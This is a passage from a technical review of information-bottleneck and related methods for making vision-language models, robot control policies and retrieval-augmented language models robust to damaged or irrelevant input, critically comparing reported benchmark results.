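The clean and perturbed features did become more alike. Their average Jensen–Shannon divergence fell from 0.068 with standard training to 0.047 with the fixed prior and 0.048 with the learned one. But EMID, which the theory is supposed to explain, fell only from 0.026 to 0.025 with the fixed prior. It fell to 0.021 with the learned prior, although that version scored lower on all three kinds of perturbed input. Either EMID is a poor guide to these scores or its estimates are too imprecise to rank the models. The divergence figures also do not rule out partial collapse.

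### Unusual questions, other models and cost

Three further datasets contain questions from real users that differ from typical training examples. The learned prior did better than the fixed one on all three.

| Dataset | Questions | Standard | Learned prior | Fixed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-Bench in-the-wild | 60 | 51.6 | 54.6 | 52.2 |
| LLaVA-Bench Wilder | 128 | 156.9 | 168.8 | 166.1 |
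| WildVision-Bench | 500 | 60.0 | 60.4 | 59.7 |

A score above 100 means the grader rated the model's answers higher than the reference answers. The learned prior clearly improved scores on the two small datasets, but made almost no difference on the largest. On four multiple-choice benchmarks, the average was 50.9% with standard training, 51.1% with the learned prior and 50.9% with the fixed one, so Vittle did not noticeably harm general ability.

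Oh and colleagues also trained a larger LLaVA model and Prism-7B, which has two image encoders and is trained in a single stage. The table gives LB-COCO scores, with Vittle using the fixed prior.

| Model and training | Clean | Image perturbed | Question perturbed | Both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, standard | 76.9 | 73.5 | 73.8 | 64.6 |
| LLaVA-v1.5-13B, Vittle | 76.8 | 74.2 | 73.9 | 65.3 |
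| Prism-7B, standard | 79.4 | 75.3 | 71.9 | 53.8 |
| Prism-7B, Vittle | 79.0 | 76.2 | 75.4 | 63.2 |

Vittle's gains were under one point on the larger LLaVA model. They were much bigger on Prism, especially when both inputs were perturbed, a setting in which the standard model was unusually weak. On POPE, however, image damage lowered Prism's score by 2.3 points with standard training and 2.6 with Vittle.

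Vittle increases the parameter count by up to 1.5%. Training took 13.4 hours instead of 11.1 on eight A100 processors, and answering a query took about 2% longer.

### Should training keep less information or more?

Oh and colleagues compared Vittle with two ways of restricting a network's weights. LoRA trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed, while weight decay pulls all the weights towards zero. They also tested two methods that, unlike a bottleneck, encourage the model to retain more information about the image. ROSS trains the model to reconstruct the image from the language model's features. In *Learning to Instruct for Visual Instruction Tuning*, Zhou, Hong and colleagues (2025) train the model to predict the instruction as well as the answer, whereas the usual loss covers only the answer. They argue that ordinary instruction tuning encourages shortcuts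 because it neglects visual understanding.

| Training method | POPE, damaged images | LB-COCO, clean | LB-COCO, both perturbed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 84.12% | 77.8 | 62.3 |
| LoRA | 80.23% | 73.4 | 39.7 |
| Weight decay | 83.97% | 74.1 | 59.5 |
| ROSS | 84.67% | 74.4 | 60.0 |
| Learning to Instruct | 84.21% | 77.5 | 58.9 |
| Vittle, fixed prior | 84.99% | 76.1 | 64.4 |

Restricting the weights did not have the same effect as the bottleneck, and LoRA made the model much more fragile. On POPE, ROSS gained nearly as much over standard training as Vittle did, even though ROSS encourages the model to keep more information. Vittle's POPE gain is therefore weak evidence that compression helps. The LB-COCO results favour Vittle more clearly, because both information-maximising methods scored below standard training when the image and question were perturbed together.

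Despite that comparison, information-maximising training can still help. Zhou and colleagues report relative gains of up to 9% on broad benchmarks and 18% on captioning, with fewer hallucinations. *V-GIFT* (2026) adds self-supervised visual tasks to instruction tuning and reports that models then rely more on the image and less on what usually follows in text. If a model fails because it ignores the image, compressing its image features further may not help.

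### A bottleneck in the projector

A vision-language model can also describe objects that are not in the picture, even when the picture is undamaged. In *Mitigating Hallucinations in Large Vision-Language Models by Adaptively Constraining Information Flow*, Bai, Guo and colleagues (2025) try to prevent this with AdaVIB, which puts a variational bottleneck in the projector and leaves the rest of the model frozen. Training uses only 5,000 image-text pairs and takes less than an hour on one processor.

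The method starts from an observation by Bai and colleagues, who compared the average image token from the projector with every word embedding in the language model and turned the similarities into a probability distribution. They found that hallucinated descriptions tended to go with a sharp distribution, in which a few words are much more similar to the average token than the rest. They interpret this as overconfidence in irrelevant visual features.

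AdaVIB therefore applies more compression to images with a sharp distribution. If h is the distribution's entropy divided by its maximum possible value, the weight for that image is:

adapted beta = −beta × ln h

At h = 0.1 the multiplier is 2.3, and at h = 0.9 it is 0.11. The basic beta was 0.0000001. In the experiments, much larger values removed information that the descriptions needed, and 0.000000001 was too small to give the full benefit.

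The table shows the percentage of descriptions that mention at least one absent object, according to a measure called CHAIR. Lower is better.

| Version | MiniGPT-4 | LLaVA-v1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 27.1% | 47.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning of the projector | 19.3% | 26.7% |
| Fine-tuning with dropout on the projector's output | 18.6% | 22.7% |
| AdaVIB without random sampling | 18.5% | 22.3% |
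| AdaVIB with a fixed beta | 17.1% | 19.2% |
| AdaVIB | 16.2% | 18.4% |

For LLaVA, fine-tuning accounted for 21.1 points of the improvement and the bottleneck for another 8.3. Dropout, which has no compression term, achieved about half of the bottleneck's gain. Without random sampling, AdaVIB did about as well as dropout, so the noise during training matters a lot. Adapting beta to each image contributed less than a point.

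A model can also score better on this measure by mentioning fewer objects. *Paying More Attention to Visual Tokens in Self-Evolving Large Multimodal Models* (2026) reports both CHAIR scores and caption recall, which measures how much of the picture's content the description covers. Together, the two make it easier to tell whether a model describes pictures more accurately or just leaves more out.

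AdaVIB also outperformed ordinary fine-tuning on POPE. On the adversarial questions, which ask about absent objects that often appear with the ones present, LLaVA's F1 score rose from 77.7 to 80.4. F1 combines the share of "yes" answers that are correct with the share of present objects that the model finds. Differences of this size need caution, because *Token-Set Choice Confounds POPE* (2026) reports that changing only which output tokens count as "yes" or "no" moved the adversarial F1 of LLaVA-1.5-7B from 76.08 to 82.21. This makes comparisons between papers unreliable, but it matters less for AdaVIB's gain over a baseline from the same experiment and may not affect tests scored from the written answer.

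Bai and colleagues measured hallucination but did not compare AdaVIB's descriptions of clean images with its descriptions of damaged copies, so their results do not show that its descriptions are steadier. The inequality linking similar posteriors to similar outputs does not apply either, because at test time AdaVIB uses the mean of each posterior without adding noise.

### A bottleneck that detects hallucinations

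*VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) leaves the generator unchanged and trains a separate detector to recognise its hallucinations. Each time the model writes a token, the detector takes as input the outputs of every attention head, the units that gather information from earlier tokens. A model with 32 layers of 32 heads and 128 outputs per head gives 131,072 numbers for each token. The detector compresses them into a Gaussian code and predicts whether the token is a hallucination. Here X is the set of head outputs and Y is the label "hallucinated" or "grounded in the image".

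The table gives the average area under the ROC curve across four models, including LLaVA-v1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL. This area is the chance that the detector assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen hallucination than to a randomly chosen grounded answer, so guessing would score 50%.

| Benchmark | VIB-Probe | DHCP, the next best detector |
|---|---|---|
| POPE | 95.92% | 95.10% |
| AMBER | 84.46% | 83.70% |
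| M-HalDetect | 86.71% | 84.76% |
| COCO-Caption | 74.95% | 72.98% |

VIB-Probe's advantage is between 0.8 and 2.0 points, but a simpler probe beat it on COCO-Caption with Qwen2.5-VL, scoring 77.11% to VIB-Probe's 76.83%. The detectors also use different internal signals, so these scores do not isolate the effect of compression.

Zhang and colleagues also use the detector to change the output. If the predicted risk is above a threshold, the program calculates which heads contribute most to it, weakens their outputs and generates the token again. They report that this reduces hallucinations. Any steadiness gained this way would come from intervening in the generator after training, since the bottleneck never restricts what the generator can use.

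### Does amplifying redundancy contradict the bottleneck?

*Self-Captioning Multimodal Interaction Tuning* recommends increasing redundancy, which sounds like the opposite of a bottleneck, but it means cross-modal redundancy, the overlap between image and text. The method divides the information that the two inputs provide about Y into four parts:

I(image, text; Y) = redundant + unique to the image + unique to the text + synergy

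Synergy is information available only from the two inputs together. The method finds training examples dominated by information unique to the image, and the model adds a caption to the text. Because the caption repeats some of what the image shows, the model can learn to use either source. On the training set of Hateful Memes, a hate speech detection dataset, captions from a 32-billion-parameter model raised the estimated redundant part from 0.055 to 0.232 and lowered the part unique to the image from 0.347 to 0.171.

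In the experiments on general question answering, a fixed share of all the training examples was captioned. The table shows the average relative changes on HallusionBench, a test with misleading images and questions.

| Models | Examples captioned | Accuracy | Errors caused by the image | Errors caused by the text | Errors caused by both | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolVLM | 25% | +2.7% | −23.6% | +9.5% | +30.3% | +8.5% |
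| SmolVLM | 50% | +4.0% | −38.3% | +15.2% | +42.9% | +16.8% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 25% | +2.4% | −34.4% | +2.9% | +23.1% | +6.2% |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 50% | +2.5% | −6.5% | −6.8% | +4.8% | +5.5% |

The main drawback was usually more errors involving the text. Similarly, in a separate test with noisy images and mistyped questions, performance generally fell less than in the standard models, but corrupted text remained a problem. More captions did not always help. In a hate-speech experiment, performance under corruption collapsed when every training example had a caption. The reported relative change was about −4.07, but the formula cannot go below −1 for a non-negative score, so the size of the failure is unclear. Captions also did harm in a humour dataset that depends on synergy, where they increased the information unique to the text instead of the redundant information.

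In principle, captioning and a bottleneck are compatible, because captioning adds a second source of information that helps with the answer, and a bottleneck is meant to keep such information. Suppose an image and its caption each reveal the same one-bit answer. A minimal representation keeps that one bit and discards details such as the image's grain and the caption's wording.

Vittle can still conflict with captioning, because its loss discourages the duplication that captioning is meant to encourage. As in the example with three copies of a bit, the objective gives no reward on clean data for checking more than one source. Vittle's penalty makes this worse because it is computed separately for the image and text features. If both sets of features store the same bit, the penalty counts it twice, although together they contain only one bit about the input. The effect may be small, since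 beta is tiny and half of the original features avoid the penalty. Training one model with captions, one with Vittle and one with both, then damaging one input at a time, would show whether it matters.

### Replication and newer models

No independent group appears to have published a replication of Vittle as of October 2026. Vittle tests its method on LLaVA-v1.5 and Prism, which are several generations old, and AdaVIB uses MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA-v1.5. VIB-Probe includes the more recent Qwen2.5-VL, but only as a model to monitor.

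Newer models may have less room to improve on POPE. *SAVAA* (2026) reports that an unmodified Qwen3-VL-8B scored 93.24% on questions about randomly chosen absent objects and 88.48% when the absent objects were common ones. With SAVAA's method, which strengthens attention to the image during generation, the model scored 93.16% on the random questions, almost the same as without it. These figures average over three image collections and are not directly comparable with Vittle's, but they suggest that a gain of less than one point on an older model may not carry over. Damaged images, altered questions and open-ended answers would be a more useful test of a bottleneck in current models, because Vittle's gains were largest there.

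## Does it help robot policies that act on camera images?

Each action a robot policy generates changes its next input. If blur makes the gripper miss a cup, the next camera image may show a scene unlike anything in the training data, and the policy has to continue from there. Damaged images can therefore do more harm to a robot than to a model that answers a single question.

A typical policy repeats three steps:

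1. As in a vision-language model, an image encoder and a projector turn each camera image into tokens that a language model can read.
2. The language model combines them with the instruction, and an action head generates one or more movements. A movement is often seven numbers, six for the position and rotation of the gripper and one that opens or closes it.
3. The robot carries out the movements, and the cameras take new images.

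OpenVLA, a widely used open policy, divides the range of each number into 256 bins and generates the bins as tokens. Other policies use flow matching, which resembles diffusion. During training, the program blends a demonstrated action with random noise, and the network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the action:

blended action = (1 − tau) × noise + tau × demonstrated action

direction to predict = demonstrated action − noise

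Tau is a random number between 0 and 1. To act, the policy starts from pure noise and follows the predicted direction in a few steps.

### How fragile the policies are

Most of the evidence comes from LIBERO, a simulated benchmark with four suites of ten tasks each. In Spatial, the robot picks up a bowl from different places and puts it on a plate. In Object, it puts a named item in a basket. The Goal tasks all share one scene, so the robot can tell what to do only from the instruction. The Long tasks have several steps.

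LIBERO-Plus is an altered version of these tasks, in which policies struggled with moved cameras and new starting positions. *RobustVLA* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2025) tested a flow-matching policy called π0 under 17 kinds of perturbation. The policy succeeded in 96.0% of clean trials and an average of 62.6% of perturbed ones. Motion blur lowered its success only to 93.7%, while dead pixels lowered it to 20.8%. Deliberate attacks are worse. *Capability and Robustness Cannot Both Be Free* (Tai, 2026) cites an earlier finding that a PGD attack that changed each pixel by at most 16 levels out of 255 reduced OpenVLA's success from 95% to under 5%.

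### A gate in the projector

In *StableVLA*, Fu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared the features of clean and corrupted images at each stage of a policy and concluded that much of the damage from corruption arises in the projector. They built the StableVLA policy by replacing the projector of VLA-Adapter, a small policy with 0.5 billion parameters.

Each image token is a list of numbers. A channel is one position in that list, read across all the tokens of an image. The new module compares channels with each other:

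gate = sigmoid(tau × QᵀK)

filtered features = V × gate

K holds the input features, Q is a learned linear transformation of them, and V is a learned nonlinear one. Tau is now a learned scale. Each entry of QᵀK multiplies two channels token by token and adds up the products, so it is large when the channels are strong in the same parts of the image. The sigmoid turns this sum into a weight between 0 and 1. An object should affect many channels in the same places, whereas sensor noise should not, so the gate is meant to let the object through and block the noise.

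The gate can be 0.5 for unrelated channels, although Fu and colleagues expect it to be near zero. Suppose an image has four tokens, two channels respond to a cup with values (0, 3, 3, 0) and (0, 2, 2, 0), and a third contains noise, (1, −1, 1, −1). Without the learned transformation, the total is 12 for the first two channels and 0 for the first and third. At tau = 0.5, the gates are 0.998 and 0.5, because the sigmoid of zero is one half. The paper's derivation includes a threshold that could lower the second gate, but its gate formula omits that threshold. The learned transformation can still close the gate by making the total strongly negative.

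### From the bottleneck to the gate

The derivation starts from the iterative algorithm that Tishby and colleagues developed for the original bottleneck. That algorithm sorts data points into clusters, and here the data points are the channels.

1. The algorithm assigns a channel to a cluster with a weight proportional to the cluster's size times exp(−beta × KL(channel ‖ cluster)). Here a larger beta means less compression.
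2. If the channel and the cluster both have Gaussian distributions and the channel's is very narrow, the KL divergence depends on the squared distance between the channel and the cluster's centre.
3. If all clusters have the same covariance and their centres have the same length, only the product of channel and centre still matters.
4. The new centre of each cluster is a weighted sum of the channels.

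An attention layer also computes a weighted sum whose weights come from products of features. If each channel belongs to exactly one cluster, its weights must add up to 1, which gives softmax, the usual normalisation in attention. If membership of each cluster is a separate yes-or-no choice, the weights follow a sigmoid. Fu and colleagues chose the sigmoid so that channels would not compete.

This shows that one step of a clustering algorithm can have the same form as the gate, but not that the trained gate compresses anything. The training procedure has no penalty on I(Z;X), and the gate adds no noise, so nothing limits how much information passes through. The derivation also doesn't use the robot's actions. It defines relevance by a "clean code" and assumes that the code's distribution for each channel is centred on that channel's own values. The algorithm therefore groups similar channels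 whether or not they help the robot act.

StableVLA also keeps an ordinary projector, a small multilayer network, alongside the gate:

features for the language model = ordinary projector(X) + tanh(lambda) × gated features(X)

With lambda at 0.3, the gated features get a weight of about 0.29 and the unfiltered features get a weight of 1. Fu and colleagues added the unfiltered path because the gate can remove fine spatial details that a robot needs for grasping. As in Vittle, the unfiltered features bypass the supposed bottleneck. In most suites, training randomly switches off the unfiltered path 30% or 40% of the time so that the policy learns to use the gated features.

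### What StableVLA achieved

Fu and colleagues tested StableVLA under 18 or 19 kinds of noise, blur, weather and digital damage. Its training included mild cropping and colour changes but none of these corruptions. The table gives success rates at the highest of five severity levels.

| Policy | Parameters | Spatial | Object | Goal | Long |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 7 billion | 14.7% | 2.7% | 16.3% | 7.0% |
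| OpenVLA-OFT | 7 billion | 72.1% | 52.8% | 70.3% | 40.3% |
| OpenPi-0.5 | 3 billion | 62.4% | 76.4% | 64.2% | 47.7% |
| VLA-Adapter | 0.5 billion | 58.5% | 29.3% | 47.3% | 26.2% |
| StableVLA | 0.5 billion | 82.0% | 70.2% | 71.9% | 45.3% |

The gains over VLA-Adapter range from 19 to 41 points, while clean success changed by at most two points in either direction. These gains are much larger than Vittle's on vision-language models. OpenPi-0.5, which had far more training data, still did better on Object and Long.

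The paper's average improvement is given as 30% in the abstract and 35.2% in the introduction. The 35.2% is a relative gain. Across the three highest levels of severity, average success rose from 58.5% to 79.1%, or by 20.6 points. OpenPi-0.5's score for a moderate change in brightness on Goal also looks wrong, because it is 8.2%, while the scores for the two larger changes are about 97%. Correcting it would raise that policy's average slightly but leave it below StableVLA's.

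The improvement nearly disappeared on CALVIN, a benchmark in which the robot attempts five tasks in a row in an unfamiliar environment. At the highest severity, the average number of completed tasks rose from 1.44 to 1.51. StableVLA did better than VLA-Adapter with blur and image compression but worse with several kinds of simulated weather. In snow, for example, it completed 1.62 tasks on average, compared with 2.73 for VLA-Adapter.

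Fu and colleagues also tested a real two-armed robot under four kinds of image damage: digital noise, digital blur, oil on the lens and a plastic cover over the lens. The table gives the success rate on clean images, then the average across the four kinds of damage, rounded to the nearest percent.

| Task | OpenPi-0.5 | VLA-Adapter | StableVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick and place | 100% → 70% | 80% → 31% | 80% → 63% |
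| Throw a basketball | 80% → 44% | 60% → 22% | 60% → 42% |
| Pour water | 70% → 40% | 40% → 15% | 40% → 28% |
| Pack a doll | 80% → 38% | 50% → 18% | 60% → 46% |

StableVLA's success rate fell the least in every task when images were damaged, so the paper ranks it as the most robust. However, OpenPi-0.5 succeeded more often on damaged images in three of the four tasks because it had a higher success rate on undamaged ones. Each setting had only ten trials, so one trial changes the success rate by ten percentage points.

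### The bottleneck or the gating design?

Tests of different projectors show which parts of the design mattered. The scores for damaged images average the three highest levels of severity.

| Projector | LIBERO, clean | LIBERO, damaged | CALVIN tasks, clean | CALVIN tasks, damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary (VLA-Adapter) | 96.2% | 58.5% | 4.14 | 1.96 |
| Sigmoid gate alone | 96.3% | 76.0% | 1.64 | 1.44 |
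| Sigmoid gate and ordinary path | 96.6% | 79.1% | 4.17 | 2.13 |
| Softmax gate and ordinary path | 89.6% | 62.8% | 0.46 | 0.46 |

The gate alone accounts for most of the improvement on LIBERO, so the robustness does not depend on the extra path. On CALVIN, damaging the images reduced the number of tasks the gate-only policy completed by only 0.20, but on clean images it completed fewer than half as many tasks as VLA-Adapter.

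The softmax version's failure is the strongest reason to doubt that the bottleneck explains the results. Softmax and sigmoid gates come from the same derivation, and softmax is closer to the original algorithm, in which a data point's cluster weights add up to 1. If the principle itself produced the robustness, both versions should have helped, but the softmax version did not. Fu and colleagues take this as confirmation of the yes-or-no assumption. A simpler explanation is that the softmax policy trained badly, since it completed fewer than half a task on average even on clean CALVIN images.

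The paper doesn't test a fair control, which would replace the gate with a module of the same size that has no connection to the bottleneck. For LIBERO, it also compares the published VLA-Adapter weights to a newly trained StableVLA whose settings were chosen for each suite. The results are good evidence that the new projector tolerates damaged images, but they only weakly support the claim that it does so by compressing information.

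### When a variational penalty did harm

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Compact Robot Policies Need Fine-Grained Visual Representations*, tested an actual compression penalty. Their policy, CoRP, has only 48.9 million parameters and generates actions by flow matching. Its image encoder produces 256 tokens per camera view. A second module, the resampler, reduces these to 48 by using 48 learned queries, each of which gathers information from all the image tokens. The instruction changes the queries:

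adjusted query = query × (1 + gamma(instruction)) + eta(instruction)

Gamma and eta are learned functions. An instruction about a bowl can therefore make the queries gather different details from one about a drawer.

Chen and colleagues trained the policy with and without the resampler, and with and without a variational penalty on each visual token. The penalty used the standard Gaussian prior.

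| Visual tokens per view | Penalty | Average success | Success on Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | No | 83.2% | 55.8% |
| 256 | Yes | 77.8% | 33.6% |
| 48 | No | 97.0% | 95.8% |
| 48 | Yes | 75.9% | 33.0% |

The token limit raised average success by 13.8 points. Adding the penalty more than reversed this gain, and success fell most on Goal, the suite that depends most on the instruction. When Chen and colleagues removed all language input, success on Goal fell to 9.2%, about what a policy would get by choosing among the ten tasks at random.

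They attribute this to the fact that the penalty does not depend on the instruction, so it pulls every token towards the same prior regardless of which details the task requires. To test this, they kept the image fixed and swapped its instruction for another task's. In the version with 48 tokens, the visual tokens changed by 49.7% without the penalty but only 13.6% with it. With all 256 tokens and no penalty, they changed by 5.4%.

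This measurement shows that the penalised tokens depended less on the instruction, but it doesn't fully explain why. The complete bottleneck objective has a prediction term that rewards any detail that helps predict the action, so an ideal solution would keep the details needed to follow the instruction. Something in the approximation, the weight or the training process must have prevented this. A prior that depends on the instruction might help, since it would not penalise the encoder for using the instruction.

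The successful version, with 48 tokens and no penalty, ended with the highest training loss of the four. The penalised policies seem to have fitted the demonstrations at least as well, yet they failed when they controlled the robot. If the penalty had simply removed the information needed to predict the demonstrated actions, these policies should have had higher losses.

The benefit of the 48 tokens is also hard to attribute to compression. Each token has 768 numbers, so at 16-bit precision the 48 tokens can hold about 590,000 bits per view. This is technically a hard capacity limit, but it is far too high to exclude much detail. The resampler may help mainly because it selects details according to the instruction. Testing a resampler with 256 outputs would separate the effect of selection from the effect of using fewer tokens.

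Chen and colleagues report only one penalty weight, 0.00000004. If the program sums the penalty over all dimensions, a view whose posteriors all had mu = 1 and sigma = 0.5 would add only about 0.001 to the loss. They did not try a range of weights, and they did not test the noisy layer with a weight of zero, so the noise may have caused some of the harm. They also trained with only one random seed. Most importantly, the LIBERO test scenes came from the same distribution as the demonstrations. The experiment shows that a variational penalty can harm a policy under normal conditions, but it does not test whether the penalty makes a policy steadier when images are damaged. In StableVLA, Fu and colleagues tested damaged images but used no penalty.

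### Is there a limit on capability and robustness together?

CoRP lost capability when its designers added a variational penalty. Tai argues that there is a general limit on how capable and robust a policy can be at once. Let A* be the expert's action, A the policy's action on a clean input X, and A′ its action on the attacked input X′ = X + d. The definitions are:

capability = I(A*;A)

robustness = I(A;A′) − I(A;d)

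The subtracted term is meant to deny credit to a policy that copies the perturbation into its actions. The bound is:

capability + robustness ≤ H(A*) + I(X;X′)

The proof is short:

1. The policy's action cannot carry more information about the expert's action than H(A*), the entropy of the expert's action.
2. The policy computes A from X and A′ from X′, so by the data-processing inequality I(A;A′) is at most I(X;X′).
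3. I(A;d) cannot be negative, so subtracting it can only lower the left-hand side.

The bound assumes a finite set of possible actions, but continuous movements can be rounded to meet this assumption. It also assumes that any randomness in computing A′ is independent of the clean input, the clean action and the perturbation. Using the same random noise for the clean and perturbed runs would break this second assumption.

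Tai's bound alone does not imply Tai's conclusion that greater robustness requires giving up some capability. The proof limits capability by H(A*) and robustness by I(X;X′), so raising one does not lower the limit on the other. One of Tai's examples reaches both limits at once. In it, the correct action is a copy of the input, and the noise is independent of the input.

Real policies are also far from the limit. For OpenVLA on Spatial, with changes of up to 8 levels out of 255, capability was about 7.5 nats and robustness about 1.4, while the right-hand side was roughly 4,000. Replacing the images with the encoder's features reduces the right-hand side to about 114 nats. A policy could therefore improve on both measures by a large factor before reaching even this tighter limit.

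Another problem with this definition of robustness is that mutual information can be high even when the two actions differ. If a policy moves left or right equally often, and a fixed perturbation always reverses its choice, the clean action exactly determines the attacked action. I(A;A′) is then ln 2, the highest possible value for two choices, and I(A;d) is zero because the perturbation never varies. The policy gets a perfect robustness score even though the attack reverses every movement. The score can also fall when it should rise. OpenVLA's score on Spatial fell from 1.37 to 0.16 nats after adversarial fine-tuning.

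A bottleneck that allows at most R nats through Z also limits both I(A*;A) and I(A;A′) to R. This restricts a policy only if R is smaller than the information it needs to act, so the bound gives no reason to keep redundant information.

### Training for the same action

*RobustVLA* provides a practical comparison, because Guo and colleagues made a policy much more robust with little loss of capability and no bottleneck. They reason that noise on the camera doesn't change the physical scene, so the correct action should stay the same. Their loss has three parts:

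loss = error on clean inputs + error on perturbed inputs + error under the worst small change to the demonstrated action

All three are flow-matching errors. The second part trains the policy to generate the demonstrated action from a perturbed image or instruction. This explicitly trains for consistent outputs, and the internal features may differ as long as the action is right. It also guards against collapse, because a policy that always produced the same action would not match the demonstrations.

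Training on every perturbation equally could waste effort on easy ones, so the program chooses among them as it goes. It gives each type a score:

score = recent increase in error + alpha × √(ln n / times chosen)

Here n is the number of training steps so far, and alpha sets how strongly the program favours types it has rarely tried. The program trains on the type with the highest score and also adds a small adversarial perturbation to the images.

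The table gives success rates on LIBERO. The third column is for ordinary training with randomly chosen input perturbations.

| Condition | π0 | Random perturbations | RobustVLA without perturbed inputs | RobustVLA without action noise | RobustVLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 96.0% | 94.8% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 95.5% |
| Dead pixels | 20.8% | 54.5% | 40.8% | 90.8% | 93.8% |
| Shifted image | 74.6% | 72.3% | 63.2% | 89.2% | 92.7% |
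| Changed colours | 61.7% | 54.0% | 53.9% | 58.7% | 69.5% |
| Reworded instruction | 78.7% | 78.8% | 81.5% | 77.7% | 91.3% |
| Constant error in the action | 23.0% | 27.6% | 44.9% | 37.0% | 42.3% |
| Average of 17 perturbations | 62.6% | 61.8% | 64.8% | 71.7% | 76.6% |

RobustVLA gained 14.0 points on average and lost only 0.5 points on clean inputs. Random perturbations did not improve the average, so exposing a policy to damaged inputs is not enough alone. Removing only the rule that chooses perturbations reduced the average to 69.3%.

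On a real robot arm, Guo and colleagues fine-tuned the policies on 25 demonstrations of a task that involved picking up a bowl. Without perturbations, every policy succeeded in every trial. Under perturbations, π0 succeeded in 37.5% of trials and RobustVLA in 92.5%. With 100 demonstrations, π0 improved to 65.0% and RobustVLA to 95.0%, so more varied data gave part of the same benefit.

This approach is limited because someone has to list the perturbations in advance. Guo and colleagues say that training did not include external pushes on the robot, and success under those pushes rose only from 37.1% to 40.8%. StableVLA's gains are more impressive in this respect, because its training included none of the test corruptions. But the two methods used different base policies and different tests, so we can't tell from their scores which works better.

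A bottleneck on the camera images cannot protect against errors in the action itself, such as those caused by a miscalibrated motor. These errors hurt π0 more than any other group of perturbations, and the policy remained weak against them after training with RobustVLA.

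## Does it help language models and their reward models ignore what is irrelevant?

Much of the irrelevant material in a language model's input comes from search. In retrieval-augmented generation, a program looks up passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt, so the model can use facts it did not learn in training. Some of these passages are off-topic or wrong, and they can cause the model to give a wrong answer to a question it would otherwise have answered correctly.

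### A bottleneck made of text

Zhu, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *An Information Bottleneck Perspective for Effective Noise Filtering on Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, put a bottleneck between the search and the generator. X is the set of retrieved passages, Y is the correct answer, and Z is a much shorter text that a filter extracts from the passages. With Q as the question, the objective is:

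minimise I(Z;X|Q) − beta × I(Z;Y|Q)

Beta here multiplies the relevance term, so a larger beta means less compression. If the passages contain nothing useful, the best Z is empty text. The generator receives only the question and Z, so information about the passages cannot bypass the bottleneck as it does in Vittle.

Z consists of words, so there is no Gaussian code and no KL penalty. Instead, a language model scores each candidate text, and lower scores are better:

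score = p(passages | question, Z, answer) − alpha × p(answer | question, Z)

The first term is high if the model could reconstruct the passages from Z, and the second is high if Z leads it to the right answer. Alpha was 10 in the experiments. The reported values of the first term are about 0.6, far too high for the probability of a 500-word text, so the calculation presumably averages over words or tokens.

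The training has three steps:

1. Four simple methods extract candidate texts from the passages. Two keep the paragraphs or sentences that contain the answer, and two look for text that overlaps with the answer, or with the question and answer together.
2. The program chooses the candidate with the lowest score and fine-tunes Llama2-7B to produce it. This model is the filter. It also learns to predict when an empty text would score better.
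3. The filter writes two texts for each question, and a further round of training makes it more likely to write the one with the lower score.

The table shows how often Llama2-13B, the generator, gave exactly the right answer on three question-answering datasets.

| Text added to the question | Words (Natural Questions) | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | HotpotQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 16.2% | 49.9% | 18.5% |
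| Top five passages | 518 | 14.7% | 40.7% | 18.3% |
| Summary by ordinary Llama2-7B | 37 | 18.3% | 51.4% | 25.9% |
| Bottleneck filter | 13 | 21.5% | 52.1% | 26.1% |

On Natural Questions, the five passages contained the answer only 35% of the time. When they were added unfiltered, the generator got wrong 55.8% of the questions it had answered correctly without them. The filter reduced this to 20.3%. Preventing these errors works out to about 5.8 of the 6.8 points the filter gained over unfiltered passages, so the filter helped mainly by removing distractions and only a little by supplying new answers.

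It is less clear that the compression term was responsible. An ordinary summary from the same 7B model came within one point of the filter on TriviaQA and HotpotQA. On Natural Questions, adding the compression term to the filter's training raised the score from 19.2% to 21.5%, but only shortened the text from an average of 13.1 words to 12.7. The term also ranked candidate texts almost exactly by length, with a correlation of 0.953, so a simple word-count penalty might have worked as well.

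These results are now mainly of historical interest. A Llama 2 model that answers 16% of the questions correctly, and gets half of those wrong when given irrelevant passages, is a poor guide to what current generators need.

### Compression without a bottleneck objective

Later methods also shorten or filter retrieved text, but most of them do not penalise information about the input. ACoRN, presented in *Noise-Robust Abstractive Compression in Retrieval-Augmented Language Models* (Kim, 2025), trains a small model, T5-large, to summarise the passages before a larger model answers. The goal is to make the correct answer as likely as possible given the summary. The summary has to be short, but there is no compression term like the one in Zhu's objective.

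Kim distinguishes two kinds of harmful passage. Irrelevant passages are related to the question but do not contain the answer, while factual-error passages give a wrong answer. When either kind accompanied useful passages, the accuracy of answers based on an untrained compressor's summaries fell by between 5.68% and 15.92%.

ACoRN adds harmful passages to the training inputs to make the compressor more robust. A larger language model writes the target summary from the useful passages alone, so the compressor learns to produce a clean summary from noisy input. This is close to the explicit alignment that Gat and colleagues used for speech. Kim reports more accurate answers, especially on datasets with many harmful passages. One weakness is that ACoRN counts any passage that contains the answer's exact words as useful. If the answer is "1912", a passage that mentions 1912 for an unrelated reason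 also qualifies.

*ParetoRAG* (2025) works at the sentence level and cuts the token count to about 30% of the original. Its results suggest that this compression complements training the generator to be robust to noise. *ReFilter* (2026) filters the evidence token by token, using the model's internal features instead of shortening the text. Its gate, like StableVLA's, does not by itself limit how much information gets through. A defence proposed in 2024 applies the bottleneck idea more broadly, compressing the user's prompt before the language model processes it.

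### Why irrelevance is hard to detect

All these methods have to identify which words matter, and that depends on the question. *Tackling the Inherent Difficulty of Noise Filtering in RAG* (Liu, Lin and Liu, 2026) gives the example of a text in which Alice and Bob are running and Bob is exhausted. If the question is how Bob feels, "exhausted" is relevant, but to establish this a model has to connect it with "Bob" in the text and with "Bob" and "feel" in the question. A language model's attention heads compare only two tokens at a time, so judging relevance takes several layers. Liu and colleagues argue that small retrieval models lack the capacity to do it reliably.

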